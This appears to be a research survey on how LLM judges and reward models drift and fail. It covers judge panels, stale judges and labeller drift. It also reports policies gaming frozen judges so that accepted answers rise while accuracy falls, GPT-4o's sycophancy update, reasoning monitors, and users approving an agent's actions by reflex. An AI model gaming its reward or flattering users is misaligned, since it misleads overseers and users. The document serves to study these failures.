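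Those disagreements can also persist across calls. One answer in Lau's study described business tools when the user may have been asking what the chatbot could do. Both Claude models gave it almost no marks for relevance or accuracy, while most of the other models rated it highly. More calls to either group would have produced similar scores, based on the same interpretation of the question.

Repeated voting has the same limit. In Yagubyan's data, a judge needed 11 votes for a 95% chance of matching its own 50-vote majority, but that majority may be wrong. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and taking more votes under either prompt would only have made a developer more certain of that prompt's answer. Sunkavalli found only one of the four English tasks on which the best judge came as close to a trained rater as a second trained rater did. In his later test,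 calibrating judges against human scores removed most of their average bias but not their disagreements about individual essays.

### Panels of judges

A panel helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. When Yang and colleagues asked the smallest Qwen3 model for one, three and five votes on each LLMBar comparison, its accuracy was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% respectively. The correlation between errors on different votes was over 0.94, so the extra votes added almost no information. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

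Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of raters, nine judges are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, and independent judges would have failed together on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

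The most accurate judge models can still make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on a general set of comparisons, but their errors were correlated at 0.56 even though the models came from three providers. Together, the three judges provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. When they compared answers for safety, their majority verdict was right 68% of the time, while a single judge averaged 71%.

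Models of different strength shared fewer errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models with downloadable weights to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the general comparisons, up from 90.0% but below the 93.3% of the three leading models alone. On the safety comparisons, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

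These studies measured the errors that judges shared at one point in time, so they don't show whether judges drift together. Averaging scores across a panel can dilute a change in one judge. If one of nine judges becomes 133 points harsher, the panel's average falls by about 15 points. Averaging doesn't dilute the effect when a developer edits a prompt that all nine judges use.

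## Training experiments: judges facing models that keep changing

A judge can become less accurate without changing, because training changes the answers it grades. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers, but 90% of wrong answers that confidently state a precise figure. If 5% of wrong answers are of the confident kind, the judge accepts 14% of all wrong answers. If training raises that share to 60%, the judge accepts 58%. Its scores then reflect quality less well, which is a loss of validity rather than grader drift. An anchor set of early answers would not reveal the problem, because the judge would still score those answers the same way.

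Training also selects for the judge's mistakes. The policy gets more reward for answers the judge overrates, so it learns to produce more of them. Even a small error can grow exponentially this way.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why reward models lose accuracy as the policy changes. A developer fits the reward model to answers from the first version of the policy. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, it fits best on the kinds of answers that were common in that version. As the policy's answers change, a different fit would be better, but more labels on the old answers would not produce it. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification.

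### The shelf life of a trained judge

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how long a trained judge stays useful. It sorts answer-writing models into a weak group (such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B) and a strong group (such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B). The weak models represent those available when a developer trains a judge, and the strong ones represent later releases. On DeepScaleR, a collection of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weak models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the strong models solved 42% to 50%.

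Each test item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The weak and strong test sets use the same questions, and none of them appeared in training.

Singh's team trained three judges with three recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a judge to imitate correct verdicts and their explanations, which GPT-4o wrote. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones, and the third recipe combines the two. Every judge had one version trained on weak answers and another trained on strong answers, with 70,000 examples each. Two differences summarise the results:

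future-proofing = weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers − its accuracy on weak answers

refresh advantage = strong-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers − weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong answers

Negative future-proofing means the old judge does worse on new answers. A positive refresh advantage means training on new answers helps. The table gives accuracies in percent and differences in percentage points.

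| Judge and recipe | Weak-trained, weak answers | Weak-trained, strong answers | Strong-trained, strong answers | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | −4.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 | −5.5 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 | −4.0 | +2.0 |
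| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 | −1.6 | +4.3 |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | −3.5 | +7.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | −3.2 | +4.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B, both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | −6.2 | +5.9 |

All three judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by an average of 3.6 points. But the gap was already 3.5 points before they had any judge training. Most of the drop may therefore come from strong models making mistakes that are harder to spot, rather than from outdated training.

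The refresh advantage, which averages 4.1 points, is better evidence of a limited shelf life because it compares two judges on the same answers. Judges did better when trained on the kind of answers they would later grade. If strong answers were simply better training material, the judges trained on them should also have done better on weak answers, but they did 1.1 points worse on average.

Singh and colleagues report that larger judges gain more from fresh data under DPO, citing a 7.6-point gain for Mistral Small 24B. But the gain calculated from their raw accuracies is 4.4 points, about the same as for Ministral 8B and less than for Llama 3.1 8B, so the raw accuracies don't support a trend with size.

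The effect also depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, the two judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong answers and gained 1.3 to 4.4 from fresh training. New questions can lower a judge's score more than stronger answers do. On DeepScaleR, Mistral Small 24B, trained with DPO on weak answers, scored 76.6% on fresh answers to questions from its training set but 68.6% on answers to new questions. Moving from weak to strong answers lowered its score by only another 3.2 points.

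#### Continuing to train the old judge

A developer can also train the old judge further on new answers. Singh's team tried this with DPO on the mathematics problems, training the judge for three passes through the weak answers and then one pass through the strong ones.

| Judge | Old judge, strong answers | After further training | Trained on strong answers from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
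| Ministral 8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Only Llama clearly improved. Singh and colleagues write that, for the other two judges, further training removes most of the advantage of starting again, but these accuracies leave gaps of 4.3 and 3.7 points. One extra pass may have been too little to close those gaps.

Future-proofing improved for all three judges, but a judge can score better on this measure by becoming less accurate on weak answers. Mistral Small 24B's score rose from −3.2 to −0.8, mainly because its accuracy on weak answers fell by 1.7 points. Developers should therefore look at the accuracies as well as the difference between them.

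### When the policy trains against the judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against a frozen judge, whereas nobody had trained the strong models in the previous study to please the judges. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, working on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each one read a problem and a solution, without the reference answer, and estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. That probability, calibrated on answers the policies gave before training, was the reward for GRPO. Training used no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

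Wang measured accuracy on 200 other problems, always taking the policy's most probable next word. The table shows eight of the twelve pairings before training and after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Policy | Policy's accuracy | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
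| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points in any pairing, and it fell sharply under the weaker judges. A developer who watched only the judge's verdicts would have seen steady progress.

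Most of the wrong solutions that were accepted were fluent but had a wrong plan or an arithmetic mistake. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted it with a score of 0.82.

A control run with true labels as the reward helps separate the judge's effect from the limits of the training recipe. With true labels, the larger policy improved by 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its flat accuracy under the best judges is weak evidence against them. Its collapse under the weakest judges is stronger evidence against those judges, because with true labels it still got 32% right after 150 steps.

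#### Gains that were not learning

Accuracy on the training problems rose in eleven of the twelve pairings, but accuracy on new problems did not. For the 0.5B policy with the 3B judge, training accuracy climbed from 24% to a peak of 39%. The policy samples its words with some randomness during training, and its samples increasingly matched the answers to which it already assigned the highest probability. After 50 steps, this policy's sampled answers had become 13 points more accurate, while its most probable answers had improved by only 0.4 points. The same concentration occurred with true labels, so it isn't a sign of exploitation. However, a developer who tracks only the accuracy of training samples can miss exploitation because of it.

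#### Which judges resisted longest

Judges that discriminated better before training let fewer new errors through. Wang measured discrimination by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across the twelve pairings, AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the eventual depth of exploitation (interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family the larger judge did better, but size did not reliably predict performance across families. With the 0.5B policy and an acceptance threshold fixed before training, the 7B Qwen judge eventually accepted 47% of wrong answers, the 8B Llama judge 76% and the 7B OLMo judge 89%.

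A rival explanation is that the capability gap between judge and policy determines how quickly the policy learns to exploit the judge. Wang compared the 3B judge and 0.5B policy with the 7B judge and 1.5B policy. The first pairing has the larger gap, so it should have taken longer to reach the main threshold for exploitation, but it got there 3.5 times sooner. Still, twelve pairings are too few to formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy becomes clearly more capable than its judge.

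*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking answers that earn unusually high rewards but have weak independent support, and testing the policy with something other than its own reward model. A second judge gives only partial protection. Wang had a 3B Llama judge score errors that Qwen judges had accepted. It accepted some of the errors from the 3B and 7B Qwen judges, but almost none from the 1.5B Qwen judge.

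### A judge whose calibration held

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) got a much better result in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics, with a frozen judge of about 27 billion parameters that had no access to the reference answers. Accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 such problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, while random rewards gave only 72.8%, so most of the gain came from the judge's reward.

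A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. To measure calibration error, answers are grouped by score, and the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers is averaged across groups. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their judge's two calibration parameters to 1,024 labelled answers from four models other than the one being trained, then kept them fixed. The judge's calibration error was 0.074 on the 25,600 answers the model wrote during training. A second judge, which was built on the same underlying model and used its ordinary next-word probabilities, had an error of 0.141.

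The average reward also stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. If the policy had learned to exploit the judge, the average reward should have risen above accuracy. This steady gap is more direct evidence of stability over time than the figure of 0.074, which pools the whole run.

Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. The judge with the larger calibration error raised accuracy to 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference could be due to chance. A judge that scores every answer too low can still train a policy well, because constant offsets cancel in GRPO. Each reward had only one training run. The company that employs both researchers also built the better-calibrated judge.

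The judge was less well calibrated on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average score was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct, and the calibration error rose to 0.11. The policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key.

This overconfidence could have arisen without the policy exploiting the judge, because the probability that an answer is correct depends on how common correct answers are. If a score of 0.8 is right when half of all answers are correct, the same evidence justifies only about 0.45 when 17% are. The judge also accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout the run, and the lack of any rise counts against exploitation.

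### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Wang | Agnihotri and Kapoor, main run |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Grade-school word problems | Competition mathematics |
| Policy's accuracy at the start | 33% or 61% | 72% |
| Size of judge | 0.6B to 8B | 27B |
| Judge's AUC | 0.68 to 0.89 before training | 0.96 during training |
| Training | 150 to 250 steps of 64 answers | 100 steps of 256 answers |
| KL penalty | None | Small |

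Calibration before training cannot explain the contrast, since Wang calibrated the judges too. The special training of the judge in the second experiment doesn't explain it either, because the ordinary judge built on the same model also improved the policy. Relative size is also an unlikely explanation. The 27B judge was about 16 times as large as its policy, but Wang's 7B judge was 14 times as large as the 0.5B policy, and that judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 16% to 47%.

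The shorter run is also an unlikely explanation. In Wang's experiment, judges typically passed the lower threshold for exploitation after 13 to 49 steps, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy wrote more answers in total. But their policy had a lower learning rate and a small penalty for moving away from its starting point, so each step may have changed it less. A shared measure of how far each policy moved would make the runs easier to compare.

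The judge's discrimination is the most plausible explanation. Its AUC of 0.96 was higher than any in Wang's experiment, where judges with better discrimination were exploited less. The policies also differed in how they could increase their reward. Wang's smaller policy barely improved even with true labels, so giving plausible wrong answers may have been its easiest way to get more reward, while the policy in the second experiment could get more by solving more problems. This difference doesn't explain the result for Wang's larger policy, which could learn from true labels but not from the judges.

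Both experiments used mathematics, where a final answer is either right or wrong. On code, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was right on only 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9, and they did not train a policy on code. Training Wang's 1.5B policy against the 27B judge, with everything else unchanged, would directly test whether the judge caused the difference in results.

### Judges that train alongside the policy

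If a fixed judge falls behind the model it grades, a developer can update the judge during training. The judge's standard may then change along with the model's answers, so a rising score could come from either change.

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. A single model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Because the model tended to favour long answers, its answers grew longer with each round of training.

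*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gave the same model a third role, that of meta-judge. The model compared two of its own judgements of an answer and picked the more accurate one, and these choices were used to train its judging. The experiment started from Llama 3 8B and ran for four rounds, training the judge directly only in the first two. To limit answer length, the researchers chose the shortest of the answers with similarly high scores.

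During training, the judge's scores shifted towards the maximum of 5. Better answers could explain some of this shift, but the meta-judge had also come to favour judgements with higher scores, which would train the judge to score leniently. When scores cluster near the maximum, it is also hard to distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

Nevertheless, the policy improved on an outside benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding training with the same length control. The scores the model gave its own answers would have been a poor measure of how much it improved.

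*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes training an evaluator and a policy together, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the main outside judge. When GPT-4.1 graded the same saved answers, the policy still beat one trained with a much larger evaluator and fixed rubrics, by 3.4 to 13.0 points on four benchmarks. The gain therefore doesn't depend on which of the two judges grades the answers, though both could share a bias.

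#### J-Zero

A judge that learns from its own verdicts can reinforce its own mistakes. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by training the judge on pairs in which one answer should be better because of how it was produced. A challenger model writes difficult tasks, a solver model answers them, and a reward model acts as the judge. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. In the other half, an answer assembled from solutions to subtasks counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

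Chu's team used Claude Opus 4.8 to check these assumptions. Its verdicts matched 87.9% of the labels of the first kind at the start and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. For the subtask pairs, they matched only 21.1% of the labels in the first round and fewer than half in each of the next two, but 70% to 80% later. The two kinds were equally common, so by Opus's verdicts only about 55% of the first round's labels were right, little better than chance, even though the labels didn't depend on the judge's scores.

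Updating the judge helped the policy. With Qwen3-4B as challenger and solver, the system with an updated judge improved for ten rounds, while the one with a frozen judge kept pace with it for three rounds and then levelled off. The updated-judge system finished 1.7 points higher on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points higher on open-ended ones. The 1.7-point gain is stronger evidence because the open-ended tasks were graded by other judge models.

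### What a fixed benchmark misses

Chu's team also tested each round's judge on RM-Bench, a fixed set of paired better and worse answers. The judge's average accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%, which is good evidence that co-training did not damage its general ability. Accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, but fell from 97.4% to 96.7% on easy pairs, where the better answer is also the more elaborate one.

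This probably happened because the judge began to give less weight to style. That is probably an improvement, but it also changes the judge's standard, and the change does not cancel out when the judge compares two answers. Chu and colleagues consider the fall on easy pairs unimportant because a strong solver rarely writes an obviously bad answer.

Accuracy on pairs also cannot show whether a judge has become uniformly harsher or more lenient, because the change shifts both scores in a pair equally. Average rewards could therefore rise across the ten rounds simply because the judge became more lenient.

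RM-Bench's answers also stay the same while the solver's change. Singh's results show that a judge can do well on old answers and less well on new ones. In J-Zero, the judge repeatedly learns to prefer answers assembled from subtasks, and the solver learns to write what the judge prefers. If both came to favour answers that cover every subtask but contain more errors, RM-Bench would reveal this only if it included similar answers. The judge already got 98.7% of RM-Bench's safety questions right at the start, so its score on them had little room to improve.

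In a more informative test, researchers would save the solver's answers from every round, get labels for them from outside the system, and have every version of the judge score them all. Differences between the versions' scores on the same answers would show how the judge's standard had changed. Tracking one version's accuracy from round to round would show how soon it needed replacing.

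## What AI developers' records show about changing graders

AI developers have published far less about their graders than examination boards have about theirs. One of the oldest and most detailed records is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which describes how OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts using 64,832 comparisons by hired raters.

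### OpenAI's check for labeller drift

The raters worked through large batches of comparisons, and each new reward model learned from all the labels collected so far. Stiennon and colleagues worried that the raters' criteria might gradually shift as new people joined and existing ones gained practice, which they called "labeler drift". To detect it, they included in most batches comparisons between the post author's own summary and one from a supervised baseline, a model trained to imitate such summaries. If raters' preferences changed, the share of choices favouring the baseline should change too. It stayed roughly constant, within noise.

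This is good evidence against a large shift in the group's preferences, but Stiennon and colleagues give no figures for the check, so the size of the noise is unknown. Suppose each batch had 300 of these comparisons and raters preferred the baseline 43% of the time, the rate for one supervised model in the final evaluation. The rates in two batches would often differ by 4 points by chance, and a real shift of 5 points could easily be mistaken for noise. A shift that size could matter in training, because the main runs used a β of only 0.05, which greatly amplifies small errors in the reward.

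The baseline also changed during the project. Raters compared the authors' summaries 5,404 times with those of a first baseline, 12,779 times with those of a second, and much less often with those of later ones. If a better baseline was introduced just as raters became harsher on its typical mistakes, the preference rate could stay level.

Raters could also have changed in ways this comparison would barely detect, such as coming to prefer longer summaries. If the baseline's summaries were about as long as the authors' own, that change would hardly move the preference rate. But it would have favoured the models trained on human feedback, which wrote longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its supervised counterpart.

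A rate for the whole group can hide opposite changes in individual raters. OpenAI had some protection against this because 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, and researchers sometimes labelled the same comparisons as raters. On one subset, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed with one another about 95% of the time. Raters and researchers also discussed difficult cases in a shared chat room, so their standards could have shifted together.

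### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can change the reward even if no grader changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that caused GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

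OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

A simple formula shows how this can happen:

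total reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × user reward

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary reward but 1.5 points lower on the user reward. If the user reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's overall lead is 1 − 2.5w. That lead falls from 1 point when w is zero to 0.5 when w is 0.2, and the flattering answer scores higher when w is above 0.4. This differs from drift in individual raters because both graders still score every answer as they did before, so an anchor set for either one would show no change. To detect the shift, the developer would have to rescore fixed answers with the combined reward.

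Users' opinions also influenced the decision to release the update. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were good, but training had already rewarded the model for pleasing users, so the test partly measured the same thing. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well.

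OpenAI presented this explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI reported no training run that left out only the user ratings, so its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery the ratings caused. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would be another deliberate change to the reward, and comparisons of results from before and after it would need the same care.

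### Safety scores from different system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model and its safety tests. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI says that scores from earlier cards that are missing from the new table "should generally not be considered directly comparable", because policies, graders, datasets and other details change. OpenAI gave nearly the same warning in the main GPT-5.6 card. In its cards from March and May 2026, it had warned only that values for older models might vary slightly from those published at launch.

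For disallowed content, the main score is the share of responses that do not break the relevant OpenAI policy. A stricter policy can therefore lower the score of an unchanged model, even if the grader applies both policies perfectly. The August card also has separate tests for users under 18, with stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders, so an answer could pass the adult test and fail the one for teenagers.

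A change in a grader can affect several scores at once. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the same policy graders marked both the disallowed-content tests and a jailbreak test. If those graders had become more lenient, both scores would have risen, and a reader might have taken the second rise as independent confirmation of the first. OpenAI replaced this jailbreak test with a harder one before it released GPT-5.4, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

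#### What testing older models again can solve

OpenAI reports older models' results beside the new model's. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for example, the score on gore was 0.867 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.703 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The difference was significant in a paired test, which compares the verdicts on the two models prompt by prompt. If the same grader marked both models under the same policy, a general increase in strictness since GPT-5.3 Instant's release can't explain the gap.

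The comparison columns only go back a few versions. In August, OpenAI compared the new models with GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant. A reader who wants to compare the new models with GPT-5.1 Instant could use GPT-5.3 as a link, because the May card has results for both. But adding the differences from the two cards assumes that any change in the tests affected all the models equally.

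The older models may also have changed. OpenAI uses their latest versions for the comparison, so a new score for GPT-5.5 Instant may differ from its launch score because of the grader, the prompts or the model itself. To isolate the grader's effect, OpenAI would need to save the answers from launch and have both the old and new graders score them.

Some of the comparison figures don't seem to come from new tests. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the May and August cards give identical results for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant on all four versions of the test, and even the average answer lengths match to the character. New answers would almost certainly have had slightly different lengths, so OpenAI probably reused the May results. This is reasonable if the grader stayed the same, but the reused results can't show whether it did.

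#### A new scoring rule for HealthBench

Deliberate revisions can change which model looks best. HealthBench can reward long answers because they have more chances to meet a criterion. In the May card, OpenAI therefore began adjusting these scores for length, subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers. It also updated the software that runs the test and recalculated older models' scores.

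| Model | Score before adjustment | Average length in characters | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 50.8 | 2,208 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 51.5 | 2,145 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 47.9 | 1,724 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 1,922 | 51.4 |

GPT-5.2 Instant scored highest before the adjustment and GPT-5.5 Instant scored highest after it, although the models' answers did not change. OpenAI published both sets of scores, so readers can see the effect of the adjustment.

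The March card gives only unadjusted scores, 63.3% for GPT-5.2 and 62.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters, compared with 2,676 for GPT-5.2. Applying the later rule would lower the scores to about 59.3% and 54.8%, widening the gap from 0.7 to 4.5 points. These estimates are rough because the software changed too.

#### When a low score leads to a review of the grader

In the March card, OpenAI also partly blames the grader for a lower score. In its monitorability tests, a monitor model reads another model's reasoning and tries to tell whether that model did something such as rely on a planted hint. A separate answer grader often supplies the verdict that counts as correct. GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of these tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory.

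OpenAI reviewed the disputed cases by hand. In many of the Memory cases, GPT-5.4 appeared to use the hint in its reasoning and the monitor flagged it, but the answer grader detected no effect on the final answer, so the test counted the flag as a false alarm. OpenAI concluded that much of the fall on both tests might come from such mismatches. It will leave the two tests out of future cards until it improves them.

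The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI describes no similar review of the tests on which GPT-5.4 did better. If a developer investigates its graders only after bad results, it will correct errors that make a model look worse and keep those that make it look better. Reported safety would then tend to rise even if the models stayed the same.

#### Anthropic's tests and staff surveys

Anthropic has also changed its tests between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced several harder safety tests because models were scoring close to the maximum on the older ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats, and judged the model's overall performance comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. On the updated tests, this comparison is sound only if Anthropic also ran the new version on Sonnet 4.6.

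Anthropic now relies more on people's judgement to assess whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, which is a threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the company could easily rule this out. Anthropic therefore also relied on a survey of 18 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. For Opus 4.6, the survey and other qualitative impressions were the main evidence, and none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could do the job.

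Employees' idea of an entry-level job may change as they hand more of the work to AI. If they start counting only the remaining tasks as the real job, they could keep answering no while the models improve. A yes-or-no question also can't reveal smaller changes in opinion if everyone answers no both times. Estimates of how much of the job each model could do would be more informative, especially if the same people rated the earlier model again.

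### Benchmarks that outlast their judges

Outside researchers often can't test old and new models with the original judge, because its provider has withdrawn it. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations that uses GPT-4 as the judge. Its table gives GPT-4 a score of 8.99 and GPT-3.5-turbo 7.94. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 26 March 2026 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 23 October 2026 for the June 2023 version. The plain name "gpt-4" also stopped working on the second date, so researchers adding a new model to the 2023 table need a different judge.

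*AlpacaEval*'s developers deliberately changed their judge in version 2.0, choosing one they considered better and cheaper. They also changed the reference model. According to the *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, the first version compared answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, while the second uses the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 as both reference and judge. A model's win rate could therefore fall between versions simply because the new reference model was stronger. The developers gave the new benchmark its own version number and let users switch back to the old one, which makes accidental comparisons between versions less likely.

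But a judge with a fixed version number can still be shut down. OpenAI lists two shutdown dates for the November 2023 preview, in March and October 2026, and both have passed. Researchers can still use the reference answers, which are saved text, but they can't use the preview to judge a new model through OpenAI's standard service. This makes the meta-rewarding experiment, which used AlpacaEval 2, hard to repeat exactly.

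OpenAI's own safety tests also use old judges. In the March and May cards, GPT-4o grades a test of whether a model treats users differently depending on the gender their names suggest. Keeping the same judge makes scores easier to compare over time. OpenAI notes that GPT-4o's ratings were consistent with human ratings, but this agreement may weaken as newer models write different kinds of answers. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the remaining GPT-4o versions from its standard service in January 2027. It may keep using them internally, but outside researchers will find it harder to check the results.

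OpenAI's March, May and August cards don't name the model that applies the HealthBench rubrics, so readers can't tell whether that model changed when OpenAI updated the software in May, or whether the grader is one of the models OpenAI is withdrawing.

Graders can also depend on a provider's evaluation software. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, including the graders developers had set up there, to shut down on 30 November 2026 and recommended another tool, Promptfoo. Moving a grader to a new tool is also a version change if that tool runs the judge differently.

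### People who approve a coding agent's actions

Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user's approval or refusal works like a simple grade of whether the action is acceptable.

Experienced users give these grades less often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users automatically approve all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

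Anthropic's explanation is that users change strategy as they gain experience, from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic describes the gradual change as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some people may simply be changing the default settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the tool.

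The higher interruption rate is some evidence that experienced users still pay attention. But a user who approves everything automatically never sees a request they could refuse, so interrupting is their main way to stop an action. The most experienced group also includes only people who kept using the tool, who may have been more trusting from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a laxer standard. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and the company thinks they often do so by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they still judge at least some of its work.

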